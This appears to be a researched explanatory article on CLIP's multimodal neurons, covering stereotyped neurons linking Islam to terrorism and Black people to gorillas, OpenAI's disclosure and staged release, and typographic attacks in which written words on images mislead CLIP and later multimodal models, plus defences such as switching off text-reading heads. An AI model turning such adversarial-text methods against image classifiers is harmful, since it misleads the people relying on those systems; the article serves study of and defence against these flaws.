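# The bias and typographic-attack findings of "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" (2021) and how they were disclosed

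## CLIP, single neurons and release practice before March 2021

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), published in the online journal Distill, described individual units inside CLIP, an image-and-text model from the AI company OpenAI, that respond to one idea whether it appears in a photograph, in a drawing or as a written word. Some of these units linked Islam and the Middle East to terrorism, or Latin America to illegal immigration. The article also showed that adding words to a picture could make CLIP misclassify it. OpenAI was reporting flaws in its own model, and it released tools and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that outsiders could use to check the findings. The article is therefore an early case of a developer deciding how to disclose problems found through interpretability, research that explains a model's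 behaviour by examining its internal parts.

### How CLIP matches images with text

OpenAI announced CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) in January 2021. The model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, or vector, and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. It was trained on pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. For each picture, the model had to pick out the accompanying text from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets, according to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*. Training adjusted both encoders so that the vectors of true pairs pointed in nearly the same direction and those of mismatched pairs did not, which is what "contrastive" means in the model's name. OpenAI had first tried to make the model produce text from the image, and found the contrastive task four to ten times more efficient.

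The finished model has no fixed list of categories. A user who wants to sort dogs from cats writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP compares the picture with both phrases. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because it needs no training on the categories in question. In OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository the score for each label is the cosine similarity between the two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), multiplied by 100 and then converted into a probability:

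$$p_i = \frac{\exp(100\cos(u, v_i))}{\sum_j \exp(100\cos(u, v_j))}$$

Here $u$ is the vector of the image, $v_i$ the vector of the $i$-th label and $p_i$ the probability of that label. The probabilities always add up to one, so some label gets the highest probability even when none of them fits, and adding a label changes the probabilities of all the others. The factor of 100 turns small differences in cosine similarity into large differences in probability. In the repository's worked example, one image is given 65.3% for "snake" and 12.3% for "turtle", although the two cosine similarities differ by less than 0.02.

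Training on captioned pictures also gave CLIP some ability to recognise writing, which standard image classifiers of the time lacked. This ability was uneven, and CLIP scored only 88% on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for people. But CLIP could read well enough for a word in a picture to affect how it classified the picture, and the typographic attack depends on this.

OpenAI built CLIP's image encoder in two ways. Goh and colleagues studied versions with a ResNet, a convolutional network, which applies the same set of detectors to every patch of the image. Other versions use a Vision Transformer, in which components called attention heads move information between parts of the image. OpenAI found the transformer about three times as efficient to train, and much of the later interpretability work on CLIP has focused on its attention heads. *Multimodal Neurons in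 Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reported multimodal neurons in a transformer too, and showed that altering their activations could remove concepts from the captions the system wrote. But a particular neuron in one trained model may not have a counterpart in another, so the March article's findings about individual neurons may not apply to every version of CLIP. Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a dedicated neuron in every CLIP model they examined.

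### What a single neuron can show

A neuron is one unit in a network, and its activation is a number for how strongly it responds to an input. The best-known example from the article is neuron 244 in RN50x4, a mid-sized ResNet version of CLIP. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues call such a neuron multimodal, and compare it with a cell in a patient's brain, described by neuroscientists in 2005, that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Earlier vision models had nothing quite like it. A person detector in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them or to text.

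The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of images through the model and look at those that activate the neuron most, which are called its dataset examples. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across neuron 244, the Spider-Man neuron, while looking at dataset examples. This method can only find images that are already in the collection, and it makes two things that often occur together hard to tell apart. In feature visualization, a program instead alters an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation, and the researcher looks at the result. The team also rendered English words as pictures and recorded which ones activated each neuron most, a sensible test for a model that can read.

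Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cars and for the heads of cats. Feature visualization produced a complete cat's head, with whiskers, and separately the chrome and corners of a car, so Goh and colleagues concluded that the neuron detects both, rather than mistaking headlights for eyes. In CLIP they found stranger pairs, including a neuron for actors and velociraptors. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% polysemantic and 6% not yet interpretable.

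Those are human judgements, and they leave much room for interpretation. The Spider-Man neuron responds to both a tarantula and a man in a red mask, which share a name and a theme. Goh and colleagues count the neuron as having one subject because they think of it as a visual version of a topic, which includes whatever tends to go with the subject, so the neuron does not specifically detect Spider-Man. The same reading applies when the topic is a region or a religion, and the things associated with those topics on the internet include prejudices.

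Researchers use the word "feature" to mean a direction in the space of activations that represents a concept. Sometimes this direction coincides with a single neuron, as seems to be the case for Spider-Man, but often it does not. OpenAI reported in its summary of the article that CLIP could often identify a staff member's photograph as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, yet the team never found a San Francisco neuron. Searching single neurons can therefore reveal an association, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model hasn't learned it.

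To see how neurons contribute to a decision, researchers fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each of the model's activations. A probe for Spider-Man pictures would presumably put a large positive weight on neuron 244. Goh and colleagues fitted a sparse probe, with an average of three neurons per category, to ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories. The correct category was among the top five predictions 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but remarkable for so few neurons. Zero-shot classification works similarly, but the text encoder supplies the weights from the wording of the label. If a label puts weight on a neuron like 244, the written word "spider" in an image can raise that label's score just as a real spider does.

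### Bias and attacks before the article

Researchers had studied bias in learned representations for years before 2021. Word embeddings represent words as vectors computed from large amounts of text. Words with similar uses lie close together, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes, such as the one in the title of a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, *Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker?* Goh and colleagues present the biased neurons in CLIP as the visual counterpart of this bias in word embeddings.

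In 2015 Google's new Photos app labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a software developer, and a friend, both of them Black, as "gorillas". After Alciné raised it publicly, Google said it was "appalled" and promised immediate action, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015). Its fix was to block the label. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) described a test in which the app found cats and kangaroos in a photo collection but not the gorillas it contained. Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the training data had included too few photographs of Black people and that too few staff had tried the feature before launch.

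Blocking a label is a crude fix, but Google could apply it because it ran the app and chose the labels. CLIP's users write the labels, and anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machine. The developer of such a model has to find the problem before release or rely on others to handle it. In March 2021, OpenAI itself drew the comparison with photo-tagging incidents when describing a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

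Attacks based on an understanding of a model's internals also had a precedent. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues (2019) collected InceptionV1's activations on a million images, arranged them on a map with similar ones close together, and used feature visualization to draw a picture for each part of the map. Comparing the regions for "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed that one detector seemed to respond to both the red stitching of a baseball and the pink mouth and white teeth of a shark. So they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the model changed its classification to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed the classification to "baseball".

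They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each. The patches produced the intended wrong label in about two images out of five, or about one in two when the researchers also chose the best corner and size. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that patches optimised by computer, which other researchers had published in 2017, work far more reliably. They were interested in these patches because people had designed them after looking at the model, and because they had used the map to find a weakness they had not known to look for. They published a notebook of runnable code so that readers could search for patches of their own. Three of the researchers, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert and Chris Olah, co-wrote the CLIP article two years later, and they were already in the habit of publishing the means of finding a flaw along with the flaw.

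OpenAI had also released *Microscope*, a public catalogue of visualizations of every neuron in the main layers of several vision models. Its stated aim was to let others quickly look at a neuron and judge claims about it for themselves.

### Staged release: GPT-2 and CLIP

OpenAI had been more cautious with its language models. When it announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, in February 2019, it withheld the full version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quoted this explanation when the full model came out. OpenAI released progressively larger versions that year, with 124 million parameters (weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

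The delay gave outside partners time to study misuse. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It is unclear how much withholding the model contributed to that, since by August OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

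In its February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI listed the large-scale generation of biased language among its reasons for withholding the full model, which it then released in stages. It also ran some in-house tests for gender, racial and religious bias, which it described as not comprehensive. It used the results to write a model card, a short document on the model's intended uses and limits, including its known biases.

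OpenAI applied milder versions of both treatments to CLIP. In January 2021 it published the code and the weights of smaller versions, and two months later it was still deciding whether and how to release the large ones. Its *Model Card* for CLIP declared every deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope for the time being, and surveillance and facial recognition always out of scope. OpenAI also declined to release the training data, so outsiders who find a troubling association in CLIP cannot trace it to the images and captions behind it. A model card cannot by itself enforce its limits once the weights are public. Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, has since counted more than 23 million downloads in a single month for one of the transformer versions, and it seems unlikely that all of them were for research.

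### The FairFace audit

The paper that introduced CLIP already contained a test for demeaning errors. OpenAI had CLIP classify 10,000 portraits zero-shot from FairFace, a face dataset balanced by race, gender and age. Fourteen labels described a man or a woman of one of seven racial groups. OpenAI added seven more: "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", and the non-human labels "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". A portrait counted as an error if one of the seven added labels scored highest. OpenAI republished the results in *Evaluating CLIP* (August 2021).

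| FairFace group | Crime-related label (%) | Non-human label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave the crime labels most often to White and Indian portraits, with Black portraits fourth. But it gave the non-human labels to Black portraits at nearly twice the rate of the next group, the same error for which Google had apologised six years before. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this, because CLIP identified gender correctly for 96.5% to 98.4% of portraits in every racial group, according to OpenAI's model card.

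The rates also depend heavily on the labels offered. CLIP put about 32.3% of the portraits of people aged 20 or under into a crime-related or non-human category, but this fell to about 8.7% when OpenAI added the label "child". Zero-shot classification always picks one of the labels offered, and the original list had labels for men and women but none for children, which helps explain the drop. CLIP therefore has no single error rate, and OpenAI gave this dependence on labels as a reason for testing the model separately for each task.

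This kind of audit can only find associations with the labels it includes. The 21 labels included no word for terrorism or immigration, so the test could not have found the associations that Goh and colleagues described two months later.

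## March 2021: the stereotyped associations and what OpenAI published

Goh and colleagues looked at what activated each neuron and named it afterwards, whereas the FairFace audit started with named categories. Their approach could therefore find associations that nobody had thought to test for.

### Terrorism, immigration and the world map

The best-known example is a unit labeled the "terrorism/Islam" neuron in the paper. It responds to images of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", and also of "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". An "illegal immigration" neuron responds to Latin American countries. In its blog post about the paper, OpenAI listed the immigration neuron as number 395 and a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism as number 1895, so that readers could look them up.

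The article and the blog post probably describe the same neuron under different names. Goh and colleagues write of a terrorism neuron that responds to the Middle East, while the blog post has a Middle East neuron with a link to terrorism. The name is a human choice and doesn't change the model. The neuron's activation rises for both "Muslim" and "Attack", so later layers can't use this neuron alone to determine which of the two words was in the picture.

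Part of the evidence comes from maps. CLIP has many region neurons, which respond to a region's place names, buildings, clothing and wildlife, to the faces of its most common ethnicity, and to the right part of an unlabelled world map. Goh and colleagues estimate that they make up about 4% of the neurons in the layer studied in RN50x4, or up to 8% on a looser definition. "Secondarily regional" neurons respond mainly to something else but also fire weakly for part of the map, as a neuron for entrepreneurship does for California and one for cold does for the Arctic. The terrorism and immigration neurons belong to this group. A weak response to a map could be an accident, so the researchers recommend checking whether the neuron responds to the same region on several maps and whether it also responds to the names of places there. For the terrorism and immigration neurons, they report which words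 and regions activate them, but not how strongly.

Goh and colleagues describe both links as seeming "Americentric or even racist". The training captions were in English, and the associations often seem to reflect an American perspective. When the team combined the neurons that respond to Russia on a map, the result responded strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that American white nationalists had adopted. The team doubted that many Russians would see Pepe as a symbol of their country.

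### The similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims"

A neuron that responds to two sorts of words could be a coincidence, since many neurons in CLIP respond to unrelated things. Goh and colleagues therefore looked for the same association across the model's activations as a whole. They rendered a word as an image, ran it through the image encoder and recorded the activations, $a_w$. They then subtracted the average activations $m$ over images of 10,000 English words, and compared what was left for two words by cosine similarity:

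$$e_w = a_w - m, \qquad \text{similarity}(w, w') = \frac{e_w \cdot e_{w'}}{\|e_w\|\,\|e_{w'}\|}$$

"Terrorist" and "Muslims" scored 0.52. No other word came as close to "Terrorist", apart from words that contain "terror".

Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" score about 0.98, which sounds far more damning but means very little. Every one of these images shows black letters on a white background, so a large part of the activations is the same whatever the word. To see the size of the effect, suppose that the part specific to each word has length 1 and is at right angles to the shared part $m$, and that the two specific parts have a similarity of 0.52. The raw score is then

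$$\frac{\|m\|^2 + 0.52}{\|m\|^2 + 1}$$

This comes to 0.98 when $\|m\|^2$ is 23, which makes the shared part nearly five times as long as the specific one. With the same shared part, two unrelated words would score 23/24, or about 0.96. The raw measure hardly separates related words from unrelated ones, and the subtraction makes the comparison informative.

A cosine of 0.52 is an angle of about 59 degrees, so the model does not treat the two words as interchangeable. The ranking is the stronger evidence, and it shows that the association is not limited to one neuron. Spelling is an unlikely explanation because the two words share few letters. However, the calculation uses only pictures of words, not photographs of Muslims, so it gives no estimate of how often CLIP would label such a photograph "terrorist". It also can't distinguish between captions that assert a link between Islam and terrorism,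 captions that object to one, and captions to news stories that happen to contain both words.

### An Africa neuron at different strengths

The most careful study of a region neuron concerned Africa. RN50x4 has three Africa neurons, and Goh and colleagues examined one that they call the East Africa neuron, although the country name it responds to most strongly is Ghana, which is in West Africa. (They admit that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences between the three.)

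The researchers divided the neuron's range of activation into equal steps and searched for images that fell into each step, using held-out data from the same source as the training data. A person then sorted more than 400 of these images into categories without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, the neuron seemed to respond mostly to ethnicity, specifically to people of African descent. The researchers suggest that a flag is rare but strong evidence of a place, while any picture of a person contains some weak evidence.

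Hiding the activations from the labeller removed one source of bias but left another, because the team's hypothesis about the neuron influenced its choice of categories and the labeller, Nick Cammarata, was one of the researchers. The method also measures only what share of the pictures at a given activation level belong to a category, not what share of all pictures in that category activate the neuron, so the result does not show that CLIP responds to most Black people in this way.

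Cammarata labelled about 650 images in the same way for the Donald Trump neuron and noticed that pictures related to Black and gay rights pushed its activation below zero. There were only four such pictures, so the team also measured the top ten Google image results for "black rights" and for "gay rights". Most fell roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. These negative values probably do not affect CLIP's output directly, because the network sets negative activations to zero before passing them on.

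A third neuron, which the team named "mental illness", responds to clinical words such as "therapy" and "disorder" and to the insults "insane" and "psycho". It fires more weakly for faces that look sad or stressed and for pictures of drugs.

### Emotion words

For emotions, Goh and colleagues went a step further and looked at how the neurons affect the match between a picture and a phrase. CLIP's last layers combine the neurons in a complicated way, which they approximated by a simpler formula:

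$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

Here $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the image neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the vector for the phrase, and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For any phrase, $W x_{\text{text}}$ assigns a weight to every image neuron. The team computed these weights for phrases such as "i am feeling jealous" and for a long list of emotion words. They then fitted a sparse classifier to find the few neurons that best distinguished one emotion from the others, and tidied the results by hand.

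Many of the combinations are sensible or funny. For example, "bored" is relaxed plus grumpy, and "surprised" is celebration plus shock. But "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, "confident" includes one for overweight people, and "accepted" includes one for LGBT symbols. If the formula is right, adding signs of Asian culture to a picture would make it match "I feel pressured" somewhat better.

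The link between "pressured" and a neuron for Asian culture is the closest the article comes to showing that a stereotype affects CLIP's output. The researchers also ran a causal check. For each emotion combination they displayed, they artificially raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word rose. But they tested only that top neuron, which for "pressured" may not be the one for Asian culture, and they used a blank image rather than a photograph of a person. They did not compare the emotions CLIP assigned to photographs of Asian people with those it assigned to others.

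### The neuron for dark-skinned people and gorillas

OpenAI reported in a single sentence of the blog post that neuron 1257 fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, and called the earlier photo-tagging incidents "unacceptable". The text of the Distill article does not mention this neuron. The blog post contains no measurements for it, so a reader cannot tell whether it responds to a visual feature that both sets of pictures share or to two separate things.

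In a related test of its behaviour, the FairFace audit, CLIP gave non-human labels to portraits of Black people far more often than to portraits of any other group. Neuron 1257 may have contributed to these errors, but OpenAI did not report whether switching it off reduced them. There was no similar test for the terrorism and immigration neurons.

### How far the neurons show bias

Goh and colleagues write that a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't necessarily make a network prejudiced, and that it could even help. For instance, CLIP's "toxic" neuron, which responds to hate speech and sexual content, might help it match a hateful picture with a caption that rebuts it. They regard such neurons as a warning sign and as a way to find biases that nobody is looking for, such as different treatment of parents when a child's drawing hangs in the background. They did not measure whether CLIP treats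 any group differently.

The article also doesn't show how common stereotyped neurons are. The researchers' figure of 76% interpretable neurons is the share that a person could label, and it doesn't show that the labels are right. The team chose the troubling neurons because they were striking rather than sampling at random.

A more general objection is that the inputs that activate a neuron most can give a false idea of what it does. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) argued that a language model neuron's top examples can suggest one simple concept when the neuron encodes something more complicated, partly because any one collection of text covers only a narrow slice of the language. Goh and colleagues knew of this problem, so they examined several neurons across their whole range of activation. Someone who saw only the top images for the Africa neuron would have called it a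 detector of flags and place names and missed its response to ethnicity. So top examples can hide a bias as well as exaggerate one. The article doesn't plot the terrorism neuron's whole range, so the evidence for that neuron, the most widely quoted finding, is thinner than the evidence for the Africa neuron.

In an EPFL thesis, Bocini (2025) proposed a stricter standard and applied it to ten highly selective neurons in the same model, RN50x4. The standard gives equal weight to four properties: how selective the neuron is, what causal effect it has, whether its response survives noise and other changes that preserve the picture's meaning, and whether people agree with the interpretation. Nearly all the published evidence on the terrorism and immigration neurons concerns selectivity.

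*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2025) traced how individual neurons in transformer versions of CLIP affect the output through later attention heads. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. If stereotyped neurons behave the same way, an average over a large, mixed set of pictures could easily miss their effect. That would not reassure the people affected, since the pictures in that 2% may well be those of one group. The ResNet versions are more complicated, because different attention heads in the last layer can pass on different parts of what a neuron responds to.

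*The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studies features instead of single neurons. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a transformer version of CLIP. The autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites CLIP's activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. They grouped the features by whether pictures or text mainly activated them, removed one group at a time, and checked how well the rest still indicated whether a picture showed a man or a woman. The probability of the original gender label fell from 0.834 to 0.785 without the picture features and to 0.828 without the text features. Removing random features lowered it to 0.815, so only part of the drop to 0.785 is specific to the picture features.

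Yan and colleagues present this as a way to detect gender bias, and they found that removing picture features affected images of women more than images of men. But the experiment shows where CLIP stores information about gender, not whether it treats men and women differently. It does suggest that this information is spread over many features. If information about religion and ethnicity is also spread out, deleting neuron 1895 would probably leave much of the association with terrorism in place.

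### Warnings, tools and weights

The article's sections on people, emotions and regions each open with a notice in which Goh and colleagues say that the discussion is "intended to be descriptive and frank about what the model learned", that they do not endorse the associations, and that the content may disturb some readers. In the notice on regions, they also mention prejudice, stereotypes and colonialism. The similarity score for "Terrorist" and "Muslims" and the emotion results, to which the notices might also apply, appear in later sections that have no notice of their own.

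OpenAI made the findings easy to check. It added RN50x4 to Microscope, its public catalogue of neurons, with feature visualizations, dataset examples and text visualizations for every neuron, including the troubling ones. OpenAI's *clip-featurevis* (2021) provided code to reproduce some of the article's diagrams. On the day of publication, the company also released the weights of RN50x4 and of another ResNet version, RN101. With the weights, outside researchers could run tests that Microscope did not allow, such as feeding in new pictures or switching a neuron off. The neuron numbers apply only to RN50x4, so researchers needed that model's weights to test the same neurons.

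OpenAI held back the larger versions for the time being, hoping that outside research on the smaller ones would help it decide whether to release them. Its researchers also understood the larger models least, since Goh and colleagues had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest and did not know why.

Kahn (2021) described the Middle East, immigration and gorilla neurons in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*, which Fortune published on the day the paper appeared. "I think you definitely see a lot of stereotyping in the model," Goh told him. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought that a fairly small number of extra training examples, chosen for the purpose, could break an inappropriate correlation. But OpenAI warned in its own blog post that the biases would probably remain even after fine-tuning (further training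 for a particular task), and that many of their effects would be hard to anticipate.

The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* covered the immigration and terrorism neurons and the decision to hold back the larger models. It also listed as a bias that CLIP divides Africa into only three regions. Goh and colleagues interpreted the three regional neurons in nearly the opposite way, because they had feared that the model would treat Africa as a single place. They did note that it represents many Western countries in more detail.

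OpenAI released the larger models in stages over the following year. RN50x16 and a mid-sized transformer came out in July 2021. RN50x64, which has about 623 million parameters compared with 178 million for RN50x4, followed in January 2022, along with the large transformer, ViT-L/14. OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14* (2022) made ViT-L/14 available on Hugging Face, and a higher-resolution version came out in April. The model card for ViT-L/14 dates the model to January 2021, so OpenAI had held it back for about a year. The card still cautioned that CLIP was "not developed for general model deployment" and that researchers should first study how it behaves in the setting where they plan to use it. OpenAI does not appear to have explained publicly why it decided to release the models, or whether research on the biased neurons influenced the decision.

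## The typographic attack from March 2021 to 2026

Because some of CLIP's neurons respond to a word as well as to the thing it names, a false label on an object can make the model classify the object as whatever the label names. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. When the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, he proposed typographic attacks as a research direction, according to the contribution notes of Goh and colleagues. Chelsea Voss tested the attacks with linear probes and zero-shot classification, and wrote the article's section on them. That section presents the neurons' strong response to text as the reason for investigating the attacks, but the notes suggest that CLIP's behaviour prompted the work at least as much.

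### Choosing the words

The team first stuck wrong handwritten labels on common objects, which often changed the classification. To measure how often, it digitally added text to 1,000 ImageNet validation images, always at the same eight positions and in the same style. An attack counted as a success if the target category became the most likely one, but images that CLIP had already put in that category did not count. Before the attack, the probe classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

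| Text added | Target category | How the team found the word | Pixels changed (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | inspecting neurons | 7.59 | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | searching category names | 8.33 | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | inspecting neurons | 8.44 | 46.5 |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | inspecting neurons | 6.99 | 36.4 |

The article's text gives 97% as the highest success rate. A brute-force search for short category names that worked as attacks produced "pizza", "iPod", "rifle", "radio" and "library", as well as "shark". Anyone could have run that search without looking inside the model. Inspecting neurons produced "meow" and "trash", which the search could not have found because they are not names of ImageNet categories. Two of the three attacks found by inspecting neurons were also the weakest in the table, so interpretability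 widened the range of attacks more than it strengthened them.

In one example, CLIP gave a photograph of a chihuahua a 17.5% probability of being "Chihuahua" and 14.3% of being "Miniature Pinscher". With "pizza" written across the photograph eight times, the probability was 83.7% for "pizza" and 1.5% for "Chihuahua". "Pizza" had not been among the eight most likely labels before, so its probability had been at most 2%, and its odds relative to "Chihuahua" rose at least 480-fold. Pretzel, broccoli and hot dog also moved into the top eight. The word seems to have activated neurons for food in general.

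A shared neuron makes this possible, in the same way that the Spider-Man neuron lets the written word "spider" count as a spider. If the text changes the activation of neuron $k$ by $\Delta a_k$, a linear probe's score for category $c$ changes by

$$\Delta s_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\Delta a_k$$

where $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that the probe has learned for that neuron from ordinary photographs. In those, a high activation of the piggy-bank neuron nearly always means a piggy bank, and the neuron presumably gets a large positive weight for that category. But it also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, so writing any of these on a picture should raise the piggy-bank score too. (The waste-container neuron responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage", and also, for no obvious reason, to necklaces.)

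Goh and colleagues compared the typographic attack with computer-optimised patches. Their best results were competitive with published ones for patches, though on a different model. A typographic attack only works on models that have learned to read, but it needs no program or access to the model, and they remark that a six-year-old could carry it out. They also tried CLIP on the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. People slow down and make more mistakes on this test, and CLIP, which can't slow down, made a great many mistakes.

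### Handwritten notes and newer models

The 2021 experiment covered one model and a few words. In *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues built a much larger test from 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word written on it. Nine people took the photographs with different phones, covering 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words. For comparison, the researchers painted over the word in a second copy of each photograph, using the colour of the note.

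Each model had to choose between two labels, the object and the written word. Guessing would score 50%, so a score well below that means the model usually chose the written word.

| Model | Word painted over (%) | Word visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50x4, the model studied in 2021 | 98.19 | 32.90 |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.22 | 33.85 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50 | 58.43 |
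| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.88 | 58.00 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 98.97 | 84.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.40 | 84.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. OpenAI's original models did far worse, and larger size did not help. RN50x64, the largest of the ResNets, scored 32.04%. Models that cut the picture into smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, and larger notes reduced accuracy more. Text added by computer had much the same effect as handwriting, which supports how Goh and colleagues measured the attack.

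Training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of one architecture, ViT-B-16, that another group had trained on different collections of captioned images. Accuracy with the word visible ranged from 68% to 92%, against 40% for OpenAI's own ViT-B-16. The model trained on one unfiltered collection scored 88.72%, but the score was only 71.15% when the collection's makers had used OpenAI's CLIP to select the best-matching image-caption pairs. This is plausibly because CLIP rates a pair highly when the caption repeats words visible in the picture, and training on such pairs gives a model more practice at reading. The vulnerability can therefore pass from one model to another through the data, without any sharing of weights. The comparison is imperfect because the collections also differ in size, and a larger version of one of them produced a more vulnerable model.

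Many later systems connect a CLIP-type encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. All the LLaVA models in the table use ViT-L-14-336, which scores 33.85% by itself. The score rises to 84.85% when the encoder is connected to a language model with 34 billion parameters, so its output evidently still contains plenty of information about the object. CLIP's zero-shot score depends on a single vector for the whole picture, whereas LLaVA's language model receives a vector for every patch, and a stronger language model seems to make better use of them. Size doesn't fully explain the scores, since a Llama model with 90 billion parameters scored only 71.01%.

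Westerhoff and colleagues tried two simple remedies, and both failed. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt made almost no difference. They also retrained a small LLaVA model with an encoder that was much more robust when tested alone. The new model scored 45.48% with the attack word visible, compared with 54.69% for the original, and it also did worse on ordinary pictures. They tried only one replacement encoder and did no tuning, so a more careful attempt might get better results.

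In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) found that the success of an attack depends on the question, so GPT-4o's loss of less than three points may not mean that the problem had nearly gone by 2025. They added misleading text to videos and counted how often a model gave the answer the text suggested. On questions about which object a video showed, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave that answer 2.60% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 1.53%. On WorldSense, a harder multiple-choice test with both sound and pictures, the rates were 56.72% and 41.01%. Without any attack, the two models chose those wrong answers about 10% of the time.

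Two differences between the tests probably matter. Without an attack, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 97% of the object questions correctly but only 69% of the WorldSense questions, so a hint was more likely to change its WorldSense answers. The messages also differed, since the spoken attack named an object in the first test but stated an answer to the question in the second. The written attack presumably followed the same pattern. Stating a wrong answer is closer to false testimony than to putting the word "pizza" on a dog. Recent models rarely mistake a labelled object for its label, but text in the picture can still mislead them when the question is hard.

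### Switching off the heads that read

Most early defences involved training. Researchers fine-tuned CLIP, learned a projection of its vectors or, in the 2023 method Defense-Prefix, trained an extra token to go with each label. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) instead located the parts of the model that process text in images and switched them off.

Hufe and colleagues' method applies to the transformer versions of CLIP, which represent each patch of the image as a vector. Another vector, the class token, gathers information from the patches through the attention heads to represent the whole image. They trained linear probes on the class token at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the written word was almost absent at first and rose steeply in the second half of the model. This suggested that a small number of heads in the later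 layers were adding the information about the word.

To find them, the researchers added text near the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little. For each head they calculated

$$T_h = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

where $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch $t$ of picture $x$ in head $h$. Each fraction is the share of the head's attention to the picture that lands on the text. Most heads showed no preference, and a few had very high scores.

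The procedure then goes down the ranking one head at a time:

1. It sets the head's contribution to the class token to zero and measures accuracy on ordinary images and on images with misleading text.
2. If accuracy on the attacked images doesn't improve, it leaves the head on and moves to the next.
3. If accuracy does improve, the head stays off, unless ordinary accuracy would then be a full percentage point or more below the original model's. In that case the procedure stops. It also stops after ten unhelpful heads in a row.

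This switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 26 of 576 in the largest. Accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures rose by 17 to 22 percentage points; in the smallest model, it rose from 46.94% to 66.84%. On photographs with real handwritten notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. Accuracy on pictures without an attack mostly stayed within a point of the original, and the largest loss was 1.74 points, on a set of aircraft pictures.

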